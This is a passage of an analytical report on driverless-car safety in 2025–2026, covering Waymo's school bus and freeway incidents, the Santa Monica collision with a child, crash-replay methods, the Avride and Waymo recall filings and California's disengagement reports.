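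The statement suggests that the public knew of only some of the incidents. Austin's district had documented 19 violations by November 20 and five more by mid-January, so most of the violations it documented came before the fix. NHTSA must have counted many incidents that happened later or that the district had not reported, perhaps including some from Waymo's own records.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. If that is right, it is real evidence of progress, because it covers four or five months of term in which Austin's buses had cameras. But a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first event that Waymo itself identified. The problem had also persisted into the spring. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing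 Austin school bus* reports that the board has been investigating a further incident, on March 25.

Waymo has also argued that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. School Bus Fleet reported that Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations in the school year. Human drivers committed the vast majority, but there are also far more of them, so a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure in the December letter.

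A violation count also mixes different causes. In the autumn, by Waymo's account, cars drove on because the software ranked another rule above waiting. In January, a car drove on because a worker had wrongly told it that the signals were off. The two events look the same to an observer, but fixing one cause does not fix the other. Later incidents therefore show that correcting the ranking was not enough to make the cars wait, but they do not prove that the November update failed to correct it. The difficulty of staying stopped may extend beyond buses. One of two Waymo recalls in November 2026 concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

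To judge the remedy, NHTSA will have to determine whether, in each later incident, the software again prioritized clearing the way, misread the signals, or acted on a remote worker's advice. For the earlier incidents, NHTSA requested the right evidence in its December letter: video alongside the predicted movements of other road users and the car's planned path, with an explanation of each decision. If the software was still prioritizing clearing the way after November 17, the repair was defective. If the later incidents all had other causes, the repair worked but Waymo had defined the problem too narrowly.

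Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces that it has solved a problem. Among other things, Koopman suggests a federal standard for testing how automated cars behave around school buses. A track test might have revealed the problem with the August release if it had included a bus that the car appeared to be delaying. It would have revealed the January failure only if it had also included the remote worker.

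## The Waymo collision with a child in Santa Monica, 2026, and the replay of crashes

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. NHTSA was already investigating how Waymo's robotaxis behaved around school buses. Within days, Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit her much harder. It based that claim on a simulation, a method engineers also use to work out which part of a driverless car caused a crash.

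The clearest account of the collision is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a set of preliminary facts released on March 3. At about 8:30 a.m., the robotaxi had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left onto 24th Street and headed north, empty. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The robotaxi reached the Suburban first, so the SUV would have hidden her until she stepped out. The robotaxi, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She had come from its left and had already crossed most of its width, so a car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her.

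The child fell, then walked to the kerb. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that first responders evaluated her with her parent present and, according to the police, reported no injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. By contrast, the Cruise car in San Francisco had pulled over before anyone could check on the person it had hit.

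NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, on January 28. It said that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that the girl had run from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, described the vehicles as queued at a stop sign. The car could not have detected her behind the vehicles in either account, but the difference affects what its software should have predicted. A car double-parked outside a school at drop-off time is strong evidence that a child is about to get out, stronger than a queue at a stop sign.

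The evaluation is meant to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA expects to examine how Waymo intended its cars to behave in and near school zones at such times, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. That is largely a question about the specification.

The girl was hit in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* inferred that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That would be true if the car was holding a steady 17 mph, but it had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. If it started to brake about 4 metres before impact, an acceleration of only 0.8 m/s² until then would mean it had left the 15 mph zone at or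 below the limit. The NTSB has not published the car's speed in the 15 mph zone or determined the probable cause of the collision.

### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so on these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

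If both drivers approach at 17 mph and brake at 7 m/s², the gap requires the robotaxi to start braking about 3.6 metres before impact and the human about 1.3 metres before it. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3 metres between those points in 0.3 seconds. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner than a person.

Waymo did not name the model, but it was probably NIEON, the benchmark it had used for years, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how to estimate when such a driver would react. Crash analysts have often used a standard reaction time, as Exponent did for the Cruise crash. But people react sooner when a conflict develops quickly, and on a real road it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. The paper's model starts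 measuring when another road user first does something the driver did not expect.

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo applies this. The response time is a straight-line function:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, and *a* and *b* come from recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Lowering *a* makes the model driver react faster, much like picking a higher percentile of the population. Waymo sets it lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so the car has to outperform a faster model driver in those cases. Once the model driver reacts, the simulation runs braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, although a real driver would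 have to choose without knowing the outcomes.

In these respects NIEON is a demanding standard. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real population of drivers matches it, because everybody sometimes looks away from the road. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested both NIEON and Waymo's system in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent, and Waymo's system reduced it by 93 percent.

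None of this establishes what a human driver would have done on 24th Street. The 84 percent figure is a simulation result. Before Waymo starts driverless service in a new area, it checks its simulator by running about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a test track with mannequins, and it requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track. These checks are good evidence about the simulated car, but they don't test the simulated human driver.

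The 14 mph figure is also sensitive to timing. On the braking assumptions above, a model driver who reacted a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later at about 16 mph. Real drivers' reaction times vary by far more than that. The robotaxi probably reacted faster than nearly any human would have, but Waymo gave a single number with no range, which is more precise than its method can support.

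### The speed of approach

A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out how the car was driven before the girl appeared. Scanlon and colleagues say a driver can prevent a collision by avoiding a conflict or by responding well once in one. Their study covers only the response, and so does NIEON, which applies once somebody else does something surprising. Waymo did not publish the approach speed it gave the model driver in Santa Monica, but "the same situation" presumably means 17 mph. A careful person who had noticed the school, the crossing guard and the children might have been going slower.

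An example, with numbers that do not come from the investigation, shows how much a car's initial speed could matter. A child appears 5 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 7.6 m/s (17 mph), the car covers 2.28 metres before it starts to brake and has 2.72 metres left. Its impact speed *v* satisfies *v*² = 7.6² − 2 × 7 × 2.72, or about 19.7, so it hits the child at 4.4 m/s. At 5.6 m/s (12.5 mph), the car covers 1.7 metres before braking and another 2.2 while braking, so it stops about a metre short of the child.

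The table adds a driver who takes twice as long to react.

| Approach speed | Impact speed with a 0.3-second reaction | Impact speed with a 0.6-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 4.4 m/s (10 mph) | 7.2 m/s (16 mph) |
| 5.6 m/s (12.5 mph) | Stops in time | 2.9 m/s (6.5 mph) |

When both drivers approach at 17 mph, as in Waymo's comparison, the quick-reacting driver hits the child at a much lower speed than the slow-reacting one. But the slow-reacting driver approaching at 12.5 mph hits the child more gently than the quick-reacting driver approaching at 17 mph. The quick-reacting driver reacts identically at both speeds, yet it stops in time at 12.5 mph and hits the child at 17 mph. The approach speed, which is a matter of specification, explains that difference, while perception and computing power do not.

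The example does not prove that 17 mph was too fast on 24th Street. A robotaxi that slowed to a crawl beside every queue of cars would hold up traffic, so developers need a rule for when to slow down, and formal safe-distance rules are one attempt to write it. If Waymo required its cars to slow down among children at drop-off time and this one did not recognise the scene, it was a capability failure. If Waymo had no such requirement, or had one that allowed 17 mph, the car behaved as its developers intended, and NHTSA would have to decide whether they should have required something different.

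Comparing the car with a model driver can hide changes in how the car itself drives. Kusano and colleagues report that one software release braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians, where the previous release had braked lightly and passed close by them. Simulated collisions increased, but measured against the model driver, NIEON, there was only one more, because the car's new behaviour also changed when NIEON began to take evasive action. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious, and it may well have been. But a benchmark that depends on the car's behaviour is poorly suited to judging whether the car should have been driving that way.

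In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that might do better, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. The company says that ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict at all. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model driver keeps predicting what another vehicle might do, initially assuming that it will follow the rules of the road. As events turn out worse than expected, surprise accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the driver then makes a new plan, which can combine braking and steering. It can replan several times before the conflict is over.

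The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car drifting across the centre line. They then tested it on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. Its median reaction times there were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is stronger validation than a fit to the data used for tuning, but all three conflicts involve another car. The model does not yet represent how well people detect sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and Schumann and colleagues say that road users hidden behind other objects need further work. The Santa Monica collision involved both sideways movement and a hidden road user. Until somebody validates ReD on such cases, investigators cannot use it to settle whether a careful driver would have slowed down. Waymo has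 released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders could attempt that validation.

### Replaying a crash one stage at a time

Putting a model human into a recorded crash replaces the entire driver. Waymo had earlier done the reverse. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, put its system into reconstructions of crashes between human drivers. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what Waymo's test cars would have done if their human operators had not taken over. These exercises can show whether a different driver would have crashed. To find out which part of a system was responsible, engineers have to replace something smaller. For a car with separate stages, the procedure is roughly this:

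1. Rebuild the scene from the car's logs and any other recordings, including what its sensors received and how everybody moved.
2. Run the original software in the rebuilt scene and check that it crashes as it did on the road. If it does not, the reconstruction is missing something.
3. Replace the output of one stage with the truth. For perception, this means a list of objects that people have checked against the recordings.
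4. Run the later stages again with the corrected input, and let the simulated car move accordingly.
5. Compare the outcomes. If the crash no longer happens, the error in that stage was a but-for cause. Then restore the original output and repeat the test on another stage.

This test is more informative than Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, which used software with several changes at once, but it still needs a faithful simulator. Waymo's simulator imitates computing delays by assigning each module its 95th-percentile completion time on the road. Repeated runs of the same software also differ slightly, because messages between modules can arrive in a different order. Kusano and colleagues found that these differences hardly affected totals over thousands of scenarios. They could change the result of a single crash decided by a few tenths of a second, so an investigator should run each version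 many times.

Step 3 is hard because a fair replacement contains only what the sensors could have detected. In Santa Monica, the true list of objects would include a girl behind a Suburban. A simulated car given this list would slow down early and probably avoid the collision, but that would not reveal an error in perception, because no sensor on the car could have seen through the Suburban. By Waymo's account, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, so a fair replacement would change little and the collision would remain.

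Planning has no true output to insert, so an investigator can only substitute a different policy, such as a limit of 12 mph beside queues near a school, and rerun the simulation. If the car then stops in time, the choice of speed was a but-for cause. The simulation cannot determine whether Waymo should have chosen the lower speed, because that depends on how often the rule would slow cars unnecessarily and how much delay is acceptable.

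Another difficulty is that, in the simplest kind of replay, other people repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the simulated robotaxi approaches more slowly, the girl still runs out at the same moment and along the same path, whereas a real child might have seen the car and waited, or hesitated in front of it. A car that brakes harder may also be hit from behind. Waymo's collision avoidance tests leave out such secondary collisions because estimating them would mean guessing how other drivers would behave. The further the simulated car departs from what the real one did, the less an investigator can infer from the recording about how other people would have acted.

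### When more than one repair would work

A replay can also find too many causes. An early example comes from openpilot, Comma AI's Level 2 driver-assistance software, which has separate modules for perception, planning and control. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, ran it in a simulator on a stretch of highway with five other vehicles, varying the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour. They counted a run as a failure if the car crashed or came within 0.1 seconds of crashing. About one in every 10,000 ten-second runs failed, or one per 1,250 miles. The rate probably would not hold on the road, because the simulation had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used, and no human to take over.

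The failures clustered in direct sunlight and heavy rain, which suggested a perception problem, but the software's debugging output from one crash showed that the planner also contributed. When the sun blinded the camera, the perception module correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but its best estimate was well forward of the car's real position. The planner made a safe plan for that estimate and took too little account of the uncertainty, so the vehicle accelerated into the car ahead. Norden and colleagues concluded that neither module had failed catastrophically and that testing either one alone would not have exposed the problem. They proposed a vision system that copes better with bad light and a planner that drives more cautiously when perception is uncertain.

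Correcting perception's output would very likely have prevented this crash, and an investigator who stopped there would have blamed perception. A more cautious planning rule might also have prevented it. Investigators who replay crashes with true outputs therefore tend to blame perception, because it is the stage for which a true output exists. To correct for this, they would also have to test other planning rules, and then combinations of changes, in case either of two errors would have caused the crash on its own.

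In 2026, Schumann and colleagues applied this test systematically to their model of a human driver, not to a driverless car. They removed the model's mechanisms one at a time and reran the conflicts. In the version of the right-turn conflict where the other car did not stop first, the full model often crashed, as people did. The model avoided every crash when it did not have to accumulate surprise before replanning, and also when its predictions of the other car's path contained no uncertainty. It avoided nearly every crash without the assumption that the other driver would obey the rules. Each mechanism therefore passes the but-for test, and the simulation gives no basis for calling one of them the cause.

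The same experiment shows why a repair that works in one replay may be a bad idea. A version of the model that didn't have to accumulate surprise reacted at once. When an oncoming car drifted only slightly into its lane, this version braked to a standstill and could not then steer out of the way, so it crashed in most of the runs in which the full model avoided a crash. Removing the uncertainty from the model's predictions prevented every crash with oncoming cars, but Schumann and colleagues point out that this worked only because of how those encounters unfolded. If the other car had swung back into its own lane, an early swerve could have caused a collision. An investigator who finds a change that prevents a crash should therefore test it on many similar scenes, including ones in which nothing went wrong.

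End-to-end systems consist of a single learned model, so they have no intermediate stage whose output an investigator could replace. Investigators can still alter the input, for example by removing the glare from the camera images or making the child visible earlier. This can show which part of the scene affected the outcome, but not whether the model failed to detect the child or detected her and had learned to drive on. Engineers could retrain the model on more cautious driving and run the crash again, but retraining may change its behaviour in many other ways. Some developers have such a model produce a list of objects alongside its commands. If the commands do not depend on that list, correcting it will not change the simulated crash, even when the model's mistake was failing to detect the child.

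## What the 2026 recalls of Avride and Waymo software say about cause

Outsiders can seldom replay a crash, because the company holds the logs. They are more likely to see the recall reports that manufacturers file with NHTSA. In 2026, Avride and Waymo filed several reports on their automated driving systems (ADS) but wrote little or nothing about causes, so readers have to infer from the remedy whether a system was incapable or wrongly specified.

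### Avride's crashes in Texas

Avride develops automated driving systems and runs some of its cars on Uber's ride-hailing platform. It began offering passenger rides in Dallas on December 3, 2025. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26003, into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. In every crash, the automated driving system was driving with an operator behind the wheel. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury.

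NHTSA wrote in *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) that the crashes "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Assertiveness is how strongly a car puts its own progress ahead of other road users'. Developers set it, for example by choosing which gaps the planner may accept, so an inappropriately assertive car has a wrong specification. Insufficient competence is a capability failure. NHTSA did not assign any crash to one or the other.

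Its staff watched video of each crash and saw cars change lanes into the path of vehicles alongside, or directly into those vehicles. Other cars did not slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead, or for vehicles moving into their lane, and some hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

The collisions with stationary objects are the best evidence of incompetence. A developer might want a car to cut into small gaps because other drivers usually make room, but a stationary object can't, and the car gains nothing by hitting it. However, a planner set to pass obstacles with very little clearance might occasionally clip one.

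The lane changes are harder to classify. A car that cuts in just ahead of another vehicle may have detected it and planned on the assumption that its driver would brake. A car that steers into a vehicle right beside it has more likely missed the vehicle or misjudged its position. Video doesn't show what the perception system detected, so to separate the two explanations NHTSA would need the object list and predicted paths from the moment the planner committed to the lane change. If both were right, the planner accepted a gap that Avride should not have allowed.

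Near misses would also help identify the cause. A car set to be too assertive should regularly take small gaps, whereas a car that sometimes fails to detect vehicles should usually leave normal gaps but occasionally steer into a space occupied by another vehicle. Avride reviewed its near-miss records and disengagement data for NHTSA, but its recall report contains no figures from them.

### What Avride changed

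Avride recalled 223 vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, filed on August 19, 2026. The company wrote that its system could veer, merge or otherwise move sideways without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or leaving it enough room. It attributed this to "scenario-dependent constraints" in which the system may make inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence".

"Constraints" could mean limits on what the system could do in certain situations, which would make this a capability failure, or the rules that restrict the planner, which belong to the specification. The words "inaccurate" and "high confidence" favour the first reading, because they describe a system that misjudged a manoeuvre and did not register its own uncertainty.

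The remedy favours the second explanation. Avride limited sideways manoeuvres, enforced restrictions on the lane the car is moving into, and stopped the system from changing lanes when it identifies a potential conflict. That last change suggests that the old software could identify a conflict and change lanes anyway, which would mean it had the information it needed but lacked a rule for using it. Avride did not mention improving detection or prediction. However, the updates may have added the conflict check itself, in which case the old software may have been unable to detect the conflict.

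Even a clearer description of the remedy would not prove the cause. A hard limit on lane changes prevents collisions whether the software failed to detect a vehicle or its planner accepted too small a gap. The order of events also weakens any inference from remedy to cause. Avride released its three updates between January 5 and March 26, before NHTSA opened the investigation. Its safety team did not identify the defect until August 13, after reviewing the incidents at NHTSA's request, when it also determined that the earlier updates had addressed the defect. The engineers may therefore have written those updates for other reasons.

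The dates also don't show how well the updates worked. Avride reported the incidents between December 2025 and April 2026, and the March update did not reach every car until April 27. Reports continued after the two January updates, but any of the later crashes could have involved a car still waiting for the March update. To judge the updates, outsiders would need the software version for each crash, which companies may ask to keep confidential. The number of incidents is also unclear. Avride wrote that NHTSA cited 21 when it opened the investigation, but the agency counted 16 in its opening document.

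Avride's recall also covers only part of what NHTSA saw. It addresses sideways manoeuvres, so it leaves out collisions with a stopped vehicle or a stationary object straight ahead, unless the car swerved first. The recall therefore covers the behaviour that could most easily be explained by assertiveness, but not the crashes that point most clearly to incompetence.

Avride counted the lack of a warning to the operator as part of the defect. A further update, which it aimed to install on all its cars by August 31, alerts the operator to a possible collision during a sideways manoeuvre. Like Uber in Tempe, Avride relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes, but it has tried to give that person more time. The alert will help only if the software detects the danger early enough, in which case it could usually cancel the manoeuvre itself.

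### Waymo's recalls

Waymo filed two recalls in the spring and early summer and two more on November 19. The details of the November recalls below come from Rivers, from Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), and from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Events | Stated defect | Interim remedy | Final remedy |
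|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, 26E026 (May) | 3,791 | One, on April 20 | On faster roads, the car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane | No driving where and when the risk of flooding is high | In development when Waymo filed |
| Freeway construction zones, 26E035 (June) | 3,871 | Six in Phoenix in April, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18 | The car may enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed | Restrictions on freeway driving | Software update, June 16 to 29 |
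| Closed freeway lanes, 26E086 (November) | 4,488 | Eight from October 1 to November 6, three on November 9 | The car may enter a closed lane and keep driving | No freeway driving | In development at the end of November |
| Manual traffic control (November) | 4,488 | One reported collision | The car may not stay stopped for hand signals | None reported | Software update, finished November 6 |

The flood happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). An empty robotaxi reached an impassable stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

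Perception had therefore found the water, which makes a specification failure more likely. The software may have had a rule to slow down for possible flooding on faster roads, where a car that stops suddenly in heavy rain risks being hit from behind. But finding water is easier than judging its depth. If Waymo required the car to stop for deep water and the car judged this water to be shallow, it was a capability failure. Requiring the car to stop for any water that might be deep would avoid the problem, but it would also strand robotaxis in ordinary rain.

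Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, as it had in the school bus recall, though an entry there could have settled the matter. In its May 11 reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report because Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, but it did not ask for the cause.

### Construction zones

The construction recall covers two sets of events that look different. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Going by Waymo's description in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this was a capability failure. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane. Waymo attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

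The first of those explanations would imply a specification failure. A closed lane is often empty, so a planner that gives too much weight to a hazard in its own lane may steer the car into the closed one. Waymo did not name the hazards, but Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* suggests that the cars were getting around backed-up traffic.

In its first filing, on June 17, Waymo promised only "software improvements" and new operating procedures. In the amended filing of July 2, it said it had improved the recognition of construction zones, given them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also said remote assistance could now more easily help a car that had entered one. These changes cover both explanations, so they give no reason to prefer either.

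Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19 until it could identify and address the root causes. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25, so it presumably thought it had identified them by then. But a week later, the amended filing still had "and/or" in its description of the defect, and the field for the cause was blank. Perhaps different cars failed for different reasons. Waymo could have tested this by replaying each of the seven events with only the recognition corrected, then with only the priorities corrected. If it did, it has not published the results.

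### Restricting where cars may drive

Waymo first responded to the floods and construction zones by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). For floods, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might be under water. In ISO 21448 terms, narrowing the ODD keeps the car away from the triggering condition but does not fix the insufficiency.

The expected number of failures is the number of times cars meet a hazard multiplied by the chance that a car responds wrongly. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 lane closures a month and wrongly enters one in 100 of them, or ten a month. If the company routes its cars away from 95 percent of the closures, they will meet 50, and the expected number of wrong entries falls to 0.5. The chance of a month with no wrong entries is then about 60 percent, even though the cars handle closures no better than before.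 A month without wrong entries after such a restriction is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has repaired the software, and it does not show whether perception or planning was at fault.

A failure inside the ODD can fairly be called a specification failure when the company should not have allowed the car to drive there. Ford, for example, allowed hands-free driving at speeds where its sensors could not be relied on. But classifying every failure inside the ODD this way, because the ODD is part of the specification, would make the distinction useless. Engineers would still need to know whether to improve the detector or change a rule before they could widen the ODD again.

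Restrictions also fail when a hazard appears where the company did not expect it. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, and the Bay Area events followed on May 18. Koopman argues that no company can track every real-world hazard in real time, and that Waymo had relied on a failed quick fix three times, counting the school buses and the floods. The flood recall has the least support in the published record of his three examples, because Waymo's May filing lists only one event and a restriction imposed the same day. However, the filing could not have included later events.

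His objection is weaker against a complete ban on freeway driving. On a mapped road, a car can always determine whether it is on a freeway, but to avoid flooded or coned-off lanes it depends on weather data and roadworks notices that may be late or wrong. The complete ban cuts service much more, which is presumably why Waymo tried narrower measures first.

### The November recalls and California's ban

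Closed-lane events continued after the June update. Waymo counted eight between October 1 and November 6. According to Wilkins, Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which sounds more like avoiding closed lanes than recognizing them better. On November 9, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

The failure of the June remedy is some evidence that the cars have trouble recognising construction zones. Waymo had by then given these zones higher priority, which does not help a car that has not recognised one. The November filing, as Wilkins quotes it, also refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so recognition is now the more likely weakness. But the June update may have worked until a later software release undid it, much as the August 2025 release disrupted the cars' behaviour around school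 buses. Press accounts of the filing mention no events between June 25 and October 1.

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal reported that the robotaxi had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. A better camera would not have helped if the officer was out of sight. The car needed to keep obeying the last signal until it detected a new one, much as Cruise's car needed to keep track of a woman after its sensors lost her. Waymo may never have required this behavior, or the software may have failed to carry it out.

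California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, before Waymo filed either recall, and announced the decision on November 17. A spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The DMV cited three robotaxis that entered a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. Rivers reported that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder. The DMV stressed that both incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18.

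Reports differ on when the cars entered the Route 101 closure. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives November 5, but KQED's November 17 report places it in the previous week, which fits the three entries that Waymo dated November 9. The date matters because the cars would have had the November 6 update on KQED's account but not on Associated Press'. The reports may also describe two separate events.

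Waymo responded that it was working with the DMV and other officials to resume freeway driving, and that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit near the Route 101 site, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo has also said that none of the 11 closed-lane events involved an injury or collision. Eleven events are too few to show that the risk is low. If one entry in five led to a collision, a run of 11 without one would still happen about 9 percent of the time.

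The company also stopped freeway driving everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had offered freeway driving: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and its cars were still off the freeways.

The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. A month without incidents under the ban would not be enough, because cars banned from freeways cannot enter closed freeway lanes. Waymo will have to show how the new software behaves at a lane closure, on a test track, in simulation or on the road. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. If it covers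 only those permits, Waymo may still be able to gather the evidence on California's freeways with a test driver at the wheel.

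## California's disengagement reports and the attempts to classify them

Most failures of a driverless car never lead to a crash or a recall, because during testing a person takes over first. These takeovers are called disengagements. For more than a decade, until it abolished the reports in April 2026, California required companies to report each disengagement and its cause, and published the results. Researchers used the reports to estimate how often each part of the system fails. Their estimates differ widely, partly because the companies described causes vaguely and partly because each research team sorted the causes into different categories.

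### What companies had to report

The old rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, mainly covered cases where the system deactivated after the technology failed or where safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The report had to state whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger began the disengagement.

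Each company filed an annual report covering the 12 months to November 30. For each disengagement, the company listed the type of road, whether a driver was on board and what caused it. The company also reported how many miles each car had driven in automated mode. The rule applied only to testing, so robotaxis in commercial service were exempt. *AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have extended the reporting requirement to them.

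The rule asked for the cause in "plain language", detailed enough for a non-technical person to understand, but it set no list of terms. It did give examples of what to mention, such as weather, traffic, construction and collisions. These are all circumstances outside the software, so a company could complete the field without naming the part that had failed. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, reproduce entries from six companies:

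- Volkswagen, 2015: "Planner not ready"
- Tesla, 2016: "Follower Output Invalid"
- Waymo, 2017: "Disengage for a software discrepancy"
- Uber, 2018: "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion"
- Apple, 2019: "Motion planning timed out"
- EasyMile, 2020: "A collision hazard in the environment ahead was detected by the software", which then made an emergency stop

Few non-technical readers would learn much from these entries. The Uber entry is dated March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the Tempe crash, and does not identify what the driver was being cautious about.

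The DMV sometimes asked for more detail. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, Waymo gave "perception discrepancies" as one of its most frequent reasons for disengagements. Waymo explained only in a supplementary report, which the DMV demanded, that this meant a failure in part of the perception system, such as a camera, lidar or radar.

Companies also reused their wording. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions in the 6,584 reports for 2023, so each description appeared about 21 times on average.

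### Three ways of counting causes

Zhang and colleagues collected the reports released from 2014 to 2020. They removed descriptions shorter than five words and all those from Apple and Uber, which kept repeating the same information. These filters would exclude four of the six entries above. Three student workers marked the causes in the remaining descriptions and sorted them into nine categories, and the researchers trained a language model on the results. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false answers, the model scored 0.90 at finding the words that stated a cause or effect. A version that also had to assign the category scored 0.75.

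The researchers then compared causes with who had begun the disengagement, for 9,511 cases. Test drivers had begun 82 percent of them.

| Cause category | Begun by the system (1,750) | Begun by test drivers (7,761) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 18% | 13% |
| Localisation and mapping | 6% | 3% |
| Planning | 44% | 18% |
| Control | 4% | 30% |
| General system problems | 25% | 7% |
| The test driver's discomfort or caution | 0% | 20% |
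| Other drivers and vehicles | Under 1% | 4% |
| Environment | 2% | 2% |
| Other | Under 1% | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that planning was the least reliable stage in disengagements begun by the system. Another explanation is that the two columns record what the software and the test driver could each detect. The software can detect that its planner has timed out. The driver feels the car brake late or drift towards the kerb, which looks like a control problem even if the controller is accurately following a bad plan. The companies could have used their logs to trace the fault further back, but the entries rarely show whether they did.

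The study also attributes more than 75 percent of disengagements to errors in perception, localisation and mapping, planning and control. That figure includes the 989 cases in the "system general" category. Without them, the four named stages account for 65 percent.

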